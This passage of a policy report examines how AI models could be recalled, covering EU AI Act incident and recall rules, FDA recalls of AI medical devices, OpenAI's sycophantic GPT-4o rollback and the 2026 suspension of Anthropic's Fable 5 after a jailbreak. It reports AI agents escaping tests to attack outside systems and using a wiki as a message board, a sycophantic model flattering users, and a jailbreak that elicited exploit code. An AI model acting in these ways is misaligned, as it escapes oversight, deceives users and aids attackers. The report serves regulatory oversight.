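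Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they happened. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and usually no later than 15 days after the provider or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The deadline makes it harder to delay a report by avoiding a decision, as General Motors did. The provider must also investigate the incident, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

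Under Article 79 of the AI Act, a national authority that finds that an AI system presents a risk and breaks the Act orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company does not act, the authority can impose the measure provisionally, and other EU countries and the Commission have three months to object. If none of them objects, the measure counts as justified throughout the EU.

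These rules will have little effect for some time. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. The monitoring and reporting duties depend on the same high-risk category, so in practice they are delayed too.

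### Incident reports for general-purpose models

The EU did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models. Article 55 applies to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. Providers must test these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the weights, and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay".

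The Act does not define that phrase in days, but the code of practice does for developers who sign it, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. The code's deadlines for a first report are close to those for high-risk systems.

| What happened | High-risk system (Article 73) | General-purpose model (code of practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
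| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days (2 if the breach of rights is widespread) | 15 days |

Under the code, the period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer updates its report at least every four weeks until the problem is resolved, then sends a final report within 60 days.

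The definition of a serious incident requires harm, so if a model tries to break into a hospital's computers and fails, the developer may not have to report it. But aircraft manufacturers must report dangerous defects even before they cause a failure. Near misses are some of the best evidence available before a first disaster, so the harm requirement leaves a serious gap in a law about systemic risk.

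### From an information request to a recall

The Commission, rather than national authorities, supervises general-purpose models through the AI Office. It can first request documents under Article 91. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access through an API or to the source code. The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September 2026, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

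The strongest measures are in Article 93 of the AI Act. Under the current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider comply with certain duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission can request that a provider reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. It can request a recall without such an evaluation, as long as the recall is "necessary and appropriate". In practice the Commission would want an evaluation first, since a developer could challenge a disproportionate measure in court.

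The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer commits to reducing the risk, the Commission can make those commitments legally binding and close the matter. This resembles the bargaining behind voluntary car recalls, but it benefits the public more because the developer cannot quietly drop a binding commitment later.

Springlex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose AI model* (2024) shows that developers also have the same right to a hearing as other manufacturers. They must normally be given at least ten working days to respond before a decision. European regulators gave airlines about a day to correct their A320s, so in an emergency the Commission would have to rely on the exception for urgent cases.

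Article 93 uses the word "request", but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing access to a model or giving misleading answers.

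### What recalling a model would mean

Article 3 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines recall and withdrawal only for AI systems. The Act also gives the Commission a power to recall models but does not define what that involves.

| Law | Who already has the product | What recall aims to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| General Product Safety Regulation | Consumers | Return of the product |
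| Market Surveillance Regulation | End users | Return of the product |
| AI Act, for AI systems | Deployers | Return to the provider, taking out of service, or disabling |
| AI Act, for general-purpose models | Not defined | Not defined |

The obvious solution is to apply the definition of recall for AI systems to models as well. Returning a model means little, because someone who sends back a file can keep a copy, but disabling it makes sense. To disable a model it hosts, the developer would cut off existing users as well as new ones. If a bank or cloud company held the weights, the developer would have to get that company to stop running the model and delete the weights. Article 93 applies only to the provider, so the Commission could not use it to order that company to do so.

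The borrowed definition of a recall concerns systems already supplied to deployers, and the Act does not count people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers. Under a literal reading, disabling a chatbot for companies but not for private users could qualify as a recall. A court would probably reject that reading, but the Commission could avoid the argument by stating exactly whose access must end.

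All these definitions also describe a measure by its aim and do not require it to succeed. A developer that asked every holder of a model's weights to delete them might have carried out a recall in the legal sense, even if most copies kept running.

The Commission would have to decide which versions a recall covers. Its July 2025 guidelines treat everything a developer builds from the same large pre-training run as one model, so a retrained or renamed version would not automatically be exempt. This is close to the presumption that later models share a defect. But it could also make a recall far too broad, because one training run may lead to several products, only one of which may be dangerous.

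Finally, the Act regulates the EU market, so a developer could comply by blocking customers in the EU while the same model kept running elsewhere. That would protect Europeans from a chatbot that gave them bad advice, but not from an agent outside the EU that attacked computers inside it.

The Commission may also be able to act through the systems built on a model. If the same company develops the model and the system, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority over the system. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the 2026 amendment also gave the office new enforcement powers. Recall is clearly defined for systems, but the office must first find that the system breaks the Act, and most of the Act's requirements for systems apply only to high-risk ones.

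### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build on other developers' models, so it no longer relies only on what developers choose to report.

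Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the office wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that more than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. The Commission did not name the companies and left out some developers it was already in close contact with.

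Several incidents then came to light in which AI agents had acted outside their developers' control. When a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied that AI companies should "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen observed that the Commission had not previously spoken publicly of recall in connection with specific incidents. Regnier's statement was a warning, and the Commission had not announced any step towards a recall.

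### What OpenAI reported

On the day Regnier spoke, independent researchers published evidence that in May OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. They said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploit.

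A week later, the Commission confirmed that it knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had sent no formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI had reported an earlier, more serious incident, in which its agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Euractiv inferred that the company might be interpreting its reporting duty narrowly.

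Whether OpenAI broke the law depends partly on facts that are still in dispute. If its agents only downloaded public files, there was probably no serious incident. If they tried to exploit the flaw but did no harm, a narrow reading of the Act would still be defensible. The duty had applied since August 2025, a year before the Commission could impose fines for breaking it.

Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI reported another incident, in which its agents used a German-language wiki as a message board. According to Cornelißen, who cites Reuters, the Commission confirmed on 7 September, two days after OpenAI publicly acknowledged the incident, that the company had filed a report. But Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported it. The accounts may differ because OpenAI filed its report only after the incident became public. Regnier refused to say when the report had arrived.

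Outsiders cannot check whether AI developers are reporting the incidents they should, because their reports to the AI Office are confidential. By contrast, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, publishes car makers' recall reports. Researchers could check developers' reporting if the AI Office published at least the dates and general subjects of the incident reports.

### Whether the Act covers models under test

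By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report by the news agency dpa-AFX. The requests concerned OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and a case in which an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, writes in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office found these insufficient.

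In both cases the agents had escaped from tests, so lawyers questioned whether the Act applied, a doubt also raised in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, much as the law on heaters does not regulate what happens in the manufacturer's workshop. Virkkunen disagreed, saying the existing rules were adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

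The text supports arguments on both sides. The exemption for work before release is broad, but it does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that reaches another company's servers is operating in the real world, although its developer did not mean to test it there. Article 55 also requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", as well as its sale and use. Including that word would have little purpose if everything before release were exempt. The lawyers can answer that Article 55 applies only to providers that have put a model on the EU market, so it does not yet cover an unreleased model.

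The Commission's case would therefore be stronger if the agents ran on a model that people in the EU could already use, or on a new version of one, because under its guidelines the test would then be part of the lifecycle of a model already on the market.

In November the Commission sent both companies further questions about the number of incidents, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Uuk also describes an open letter in which several organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers urged EU leaders to use their full range of powers, up to removing models from the market. The signatories wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers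 declare about themselves.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could begin that month or in January. Its sources said the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

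A recall would be a poor remedy in these two cases, because when a model escapes from a test before its release, there is no supply to stop. The developer needs to change how it isolates and monitors its models during testing. The Commission could request that change under Article 93, or accept a binding commitment to make it, but only if the Act applies to testing before release.

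## What recalls of AI-enabled medical devices show

Manufacturers have recalled dozens of medical devices that contain AI, so researchers can study which AI products companies recall, how soon and why. AI-enabled devices range from software that checks brain scans for signs of stroke to complete scanners and a few implants. *AEGIS*, a paper on overseeing medical AI after it goes on sale, reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 of them by June 2026. Recall figures may understate how often these devices are faulty, because a company can recall a device only for a fault that somebody has noticed, and faults in AI are often hard to notice.

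### What the FDA counts as a device recall

As with other products the FDA regulates, a device recall can be a correction or a removal, provided the device breaks the law seriously enough for the agency to take legal action. According to FDA's *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*, a correction can be a repair, an adjustment or a new label. For example, if a software error makes an infusion pump give patients too little of a drug and the manufacturer sends staff to hospitals to install new software, that is a recall, even though the pumps stay in the hospitals.

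The FDA calls an improvement to a device that already works as promised an "enhancement" rather than a recall. Its *Distinguishing Medical Device Recalls from Medical Device Enhancements* (2014) gives the example of a blood test with a stated sensitivity of 95%, meaning it detects 95% of the cases it should. If the sensitivity has slipped to 90% and the manufacturer restores it to 95%, the FDA would generally call this a recall. Raising it from 95% to 98% would be an enhancement. The FDA can make this distinction only because the manufacturer has stated how well the test should work.

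The FDA puts each recall in one of three classes, which the federal regulations in the eCFR define by the danger to health.

- Class I: there is a reasonable probability of serious harm or death.
- Class II: the device may cause temporary or reversible harm, or there is a remote chance of serious harm.
- Class III: the device is not likely to cause harm.

Companies start almost all device recalls themselves. If a correction or removal reduces a risk to health, the company must report it to the FDA within ten working days of starting it. The FDA can also order a device recall when there is a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, a power it lacks for most medicines. It first orders the company to stop distributing the device and to tell doctors and hospitals to stop using it. The company can then ask for a hearing, and the FDA can later extend the order to a recall.

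### Clearance without new clinical testing

Nearly all AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The manufacturer does not have to test the device prospectively, by trying it on new patients and following the results. If the older device came to market in the same way, there may be little clinical evidence for either. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* describes how these gaps in evidence pass from one device to the next.

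*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examines whether recalls are linked to missing clinical validation. In this cross-sectional study, the researchers matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices. They counted a recall once for every device it covered, so a single problem could add several to the total. Wrong diagnoses or measurements accounted for 109 of the recalls, and lost or delayed functions for 44.

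Of the 182 recalls, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, about double the share for all 510(k) devices. That figure is a share of recalls, and 96.6% of the devices had no recall in their first year. Many of the devices were also too new to have had a late recall, which raises the share of early ones.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead followed a cohort of 903 devices from authorisation until a recall or the end of August 2024. Companies recalled 2.6% of the devices with a reported clinical performance study, 7.8% of those without one, and 7.2% of those for which this information was missing.

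| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices recalled | 60 of 950 (6.3%) | 43 of 903 (4.8%) |
| Timing | 43.4% of recalls within a year of clearance | Median of 458 days from authorisation to recall |
| Link with missing clinical evidence | Odds of recall 2.8 times as high without reported validation (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7) | Rate of recall 1.39 times as high where study information was missing (95% interval 0.84 to 3.52) |

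The second result is much weaker than the first. In the raw figures, devices with missing information had nearly three times the recall rate of devices with a study, but the ratio fell to 1.39 once Ren and colleagues adjusted for other device features. Their statistical method also pulls weak associations towards zero. The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference. They reported an increased risk whenever its estimated probability was at least 80%, a lenient threshold. Both studies also started from the FDA's list of AI devices, so they cover many of the same products and the second is not an independent check on the first.

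Hardware made a clearer difference. Companies had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of standalone software. A scanner has more parts that can break, so many of these recalls may have been unrelated to AI. Companies may also fix standalone software without announcing it. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they could not count software updates that nobody had labelled as recalls.

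*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) examined 162 recalls of AI devices and found that companies blamed software design for 42%, compared with 7% for 510(k) devices in general. Changes to a product after launch accounted for only 7%. However, companies were still investigating 23% of the recalls, and "software design" could mean either a badly trained model or an ordinary programming error.

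### Worse products or better detection

None of these studies can show that skipping clinical tests causes recalls. Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers behind the 2025 study, told MedTech Dive that the lack of required studies was "one of the most important drivers of the recalls". That is plausible, but manufacturers may test some kinds of device more than others, and device kinds may also differ in how often they fail. The researchers adjusted for medical specialty and some other differences between devices, but could not adjust for all of them.

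More recalls can also mean better detection. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in the 2025 study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch products too quickly. But a large company may also have more customers to notice faults and more staff to investigate complaints. Suppose two companies sell equally inaccurate software for reading scans, but one checks 10,000 results a year against the patients' final diagnoses and the other checks none. Only the first is likely to find the fault and recall its product, so it will have the worse recall record.

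This bias could also hide part of the benefit of clinical testing, if companies that skip tests before launch are less likely to look for faults afterwards. In a fairer comparison, an independent laboratory would run a random sample of devices on the same scans, with known diagnoses, to measure errors directly, whether or not anyone had complained about them.

Dai proposes letting the FDA revoke a device's clearance after five years if the manufacturer has published no clinical data or other proof that the device works in practice. Patients have good reason to want such evidence, so the case for this proposal does not depend on the recall statistics.

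### Why AI failures rarely reach the database

Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. The rule therefore covers some of the near misses that the EU's AI Act leaves out. Even so, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found only 943 reports linked to 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them.

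The reports were also incomplete. None recorded where the event happened, and 73% did not show whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general. Two reports concerned deaths, but neither gave any reason to think the device was responsible. In another case, a heart test missed a patient's disease and the company reported an injury, then found that a human analyst had made the mistake. As with medicines, the database does not count how often people use each product, so it cannot show which product is safer.

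A wrong answer from AI can look just like a right one, whereas a broken pump usually stops or sounds an alarm. If software overlooks a small tumour and the radiologist agrees, the mistake may go unnoticed until the patient falls ill, and by then the radiologist may get the blame. Doctors who find a tool unhelpful may ignore it, which leaves them with nothing to report.

Some faults show up only across many cases. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the estimate may still be right, because it allowed a 20% chance of that. But if the device gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 are ill, its estimates are badly wrong. Someone has to collect all 100 results to see this, which a system built on reports about individual patients does not do.

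Accuracy can also decline slowly as a hospital's patients become less like those in the training data, and the FDA does not treat gradual decline as a reportable event. Babic and colleagues therefore propose that manufacturers report quarterly on changes in training data and conditions of use, and on the device's performance. This would help most if manufacturers had to measure performance on new cases, because otherwise they could report only the changes they already knew about.

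### Approving changes in advance

Retraining can correct such a decline, but a significant change to a device may need a new application to the FDA. Under a predetermined change control plan, the agency approves a range of future changes along with the device, and the company can then make them without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects.

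The makers of Fibresolve, an AI system that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, have used such a plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the sensitivity and specificity targets set for the original device. The developers tested it on patients whose data they had not used for training, and checked that it did no worse than the previous version in particular patient groups.

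A plan covers only what the company can foresee. It does not give the company general permission to let a device keep learning on its own, add new uses, or replace the model without limits, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*. The EU is considering adding similar plans to its own device law. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* warns that developers of innovative AI often cannot predict, when they apply, what they will later change.

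### The AI Airlock workshop

In February 2026, Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) held a workshop on change plans as part of AI Airlock, its programme for trying out ways to regulate medical AI. Participants from industry, medicine and government tested the idea on three real products. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshop* reports their views and is not official policy.

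Participants agreed that surveillance shows how a device performs in use, while a change plan describes what changes the company may make to it. The two can work together if the plan sets thresholds in advance. For example, a fall in accuracy for one group of patients could trigger retraining that the regulator has already approved, while a more serious problem could suspend all planned updates. But participants noted that a change plan is not generally meant to deal with device failures. A company should not be able to treat a dangerous fault as a routine update.

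They also worried that small changes could add up. If a plan allows any update that lowers sensitivity by no more than one percentage point from the previous version, ten updates could lower a device's sensitivity from 95% to 85%. Testing each update against the original targets, as Fibresolve's developers did, would prevent this.

One of the products, NHS Safe Summarisation, uses a large language model to summarise patients' records for doctors. Its developers can change the model, its instructions, the documents it can consult or the software around it, and a change to one part can affect how the others work. Participants thought a plan could cover small changes to the instructions, but usually not a switch to another version of the model.

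Testing is harder too, because the model can summarise the same record differently each time. Evaluators have to check many summaries for invented facts, omissions and misplaced emphasis. Doctors review what the tool writes, but they may check less carefully as they come to trust it. If they start spending less time on each summary, that could be a warning, though it might also mean that the summaries have improved.

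The workshop also discussed rollback, or replacing a deployed model version with an earlier one. Participants wanted plans to specify when this would happen and how users would hear of it, and wanted any rollback for safety reasons to inform surveillance. Sometimes a hospital might have to stop using AI altogether, but that could be difficult once it had reorganised its staffing and workflows around the tool.

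### Models without a single intended use

Workshop participants saw a device's intended purpose as the main reference for judging changes to it. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so a new version may be better for programmers but worse for patients. For most uses, no developer has promised accuracy comparable to the blood test's 95%.

Developers cannot avoid device law simply by disclaiming medical use. OpenAI states that ChatGPT is not a medical device, but *Total product lifecycle regulatory considerations and recommendations for generative AI-enabled medical devices* explains that American and European regulators also consider a product's labelling, marketing claims and function. People increasingly use general-purpose models for decisions about their health, as *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes.

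A regulator could still borrow the FDA's distinction between a recall and an enhancement for a few dangerous behaviours. It could require a developer to state how often its model refuses to help make a nerve agent in a standard test, and treat any lower rate as grounds for a recall. To stop developers from setting the rate too low, it could require each new model to do at least as well as the one before. But as the 510(k) route shows, this works badly if the first product in the chain was never properly tested. A more capable model may also need better safeguards than its predecessor, since its failures could do more harm.

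Change plans would suit routine adjustments to filters and instructions better than new models, whose abilities a developer cannot fully list in advance. A supplier may also change or retire, on its own schedule, a model that other companies have built on. A hospital's summarisation tool could then need a full reassessment even though its maker had changed nothing. The tool's maker would need advance notice, and access to the old version until it had tested the new one.

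## Withdrawing a model that runs on its developer's servers

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled its two newest models for everyone within five hours of receiving an order from the US government, after researchers had found a way past one model's safeguards. Its customers got no notice, which a company that builds on another developer's model would want before that model is withdrawn. The withdrawal was faster than the A320 corrections that some airlines completed within days. People still disagree about whether the models should have gone offline at all, and a developer that holds the weights can choose from many milder corrections.

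### Corrections short of a shutdown

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is an early account of what a developer can do when a model proves dangerous after release. It draws on how security teams respond to computer break-ins. The developer can limit who uses the model, how often, for what purposes and with which features, or shut it down. Some limits are small, such as reducing how much of a long conversation the model can process at once. The most drastic option is to destroy the model and everything associated with it. These options apply only where the developer controls access, because most of the limits could not be enforced on an open-weight model.

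The main corrections differ in what they stop and whom they inconvenience.

| Correction | What it can stop | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Block a type of request | A known kind of misuse | People whose harmless requests look similar |
| Send the request to a weaker model | Misuse that needs the stronger model's abilities | People who need those abilities for legitimate work |
| Limit the speed or volume of use | Misuse on a large scale | Heavy users |
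| Limit access to approved users | Misuse by strangers | Everyone not on the list |
| Remove a tool, such as web browsing | Harm that the model can do only with that tool | Customers whose products rely on it |
| Roll back to an earlier version | Faults that the latest version introduced | People who relied on its improvements |
| Shut the model down | All further use of the model on the service | All its users |

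A developer can combine these measures. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that if someone used a model to design a dangerous pathogen, the developer might keep the model running only for safety-critical customers and move everyone else to the previous one until it had fixed the problem. In one of their imagined cases, though, a company decides against keeping a list of approved customers because attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

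Some corrections have to work automatically, because blocking a user after they have received instructions for making a pathogen is too late. Others need human judgement, and the developer has to decide in advance who may make them. O'Brien and colleagues pointed to Toyota's production line, where any worker can stop production by pulling a cord.

They also expected shutdowns to become harder. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many customers depended on either. A company whose model runs inside thousands of other products has more to lose by withdrawing it, and may lose those customers to a less cautious competitor.

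### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update that almost everyone agreed was faulty. It had released the update, a new version of ChatGPT's default model, GPT-4o, over 24 and 25 April. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Many soon noticed the change, and VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that the chatbot praised almost any idea and even supported delusions.

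OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's timeline. Staff monitored the update over the weekend and by Sunday saw that it was not behaving as intended. Late that night they tried to reduce the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old version back first and paying users later on Tuesday. The faulty version had been fully deployed for about four days.

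Some of OpenAI's expert testers had warned before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead. Its release process had no specific test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. That trial was poorly suited to finding this fault, because people often enjoy flattery. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, which probably made the flattery worse.

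OpenAI had not announced the update prominently because it expected the effects to be subtle. This made the fault harder for outsiders to trace, just as GM had made its ignition switch fault harder to trace by changing the switch without changing its part number. OpenAI later promised fuller release notes and said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

No regulator took part in OpenAI's rollback. The company could act quickly because it still had the previous version and did not have to persuade anyone that the new one was worse. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about whether there was a serious fault to correct.

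### The launch of Fable 5 and the Amazon report

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted organisations that would use it to defend their systems. It offered Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set the classifiers strictly enough to block many harmless requests too, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

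Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total helping Anthropic look for ways round these safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company had warned that narrower jailbreaks were likely.

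Researchers at Amazon, which is among Anthropic's largest investors and also sells access to its models, soon found one. They prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the weakness. Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws.

Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. The government found out partly by chance, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a call with White House officials that had been arranged for another purpose. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios'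 *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

### The order of 12 June

Officials first tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 p.m. on Friday the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both down, citing a national security threat without giving details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, which administers American export controls. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including people in the United States and its own staff.

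Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

The letter did not specify the danger. Most of what is public about the government's reasons comes from a post by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, and from unnamed officials. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had shown how to bypass the safeguards, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon". White House officials called the controls a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate, according to Fortune (2026).

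The jailbreak may not have been the only reason. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), a person familiar with the matter said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their talks. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic had then added about 50 more.

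If these worries influenced the order, fixing the jailbreak would have addressed only part of the government's concern. A developer cannot correct a problem the regulator has not described. Anthropic was also in court with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models, and some people saw the order as a reprisal, which Sacks denied.

### Anthropic's objection and its tests

Anthropic complied but argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason for "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It said that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop the release of new models. It still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set by statute.

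The company then tried the same tasks on other models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration of an attack, even Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker ones. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic showed the Amazon report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). (Spencer Fane is a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order.)

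These tests are good evidence that the results in the Amazon report gave attackers nothing new, but they are weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself. Fable 5 could in principle find flaws that the other models miss, so the important question was whether the jailbreak would make it do that. Anthropic said the jailbreak had exposed no abilities unique to a Mythos-class model, but the company had an interest in that conclusion. Government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

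### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington for talks that weekend, but by Tuesday they had reached an impasse. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

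By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. But attackers can try repeatedly. If one attempt in a hundred got through at random, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer can reduce this risk by closing accounts that keep triggering the classifier. Anthropic also said that what did get through would not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

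The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for the increase, so outsiders cannot compare that increase with the benefit.

The correction may have had little benefit. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, which had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own tests. If those tests were right, some users would get much the same answer from Opus 4.8. The correction would matter more if the technique could also have led Fable 5 to flaws that Opus 4.8 cannot find.

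### A fast withdrawal on thin evidence

The June withdrawal stopped almost all use of the model within hours, far faster than most vehicle recalls. The steps before the withdrawal were much weaker.

The government heard about the jailbreak because a chief executive had access to senior officials, which most researchers lack. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. When Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the company's model gave step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, he received only an automated reply.

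Detection should include checking whether a report points to a new danger. A regulator's engineers could have repeated Amazon's test on Fable 5 and competing models, perhaps in a day. Instead, Anthropic published the main comparison 18 days after the order. Anthropic said that on the day of the order, the government gave it only verbal evidence.

A regulator can be right to act before an investigation is complete, as EASA was with the A320. But EASA's order named the suspect computer, the danger and the remedy, while the June letter named none of these. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a national security threat because they did not reach the level Mythos had set. That is a reason to worry about the model's capability, but it does not show how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a withdrawal.

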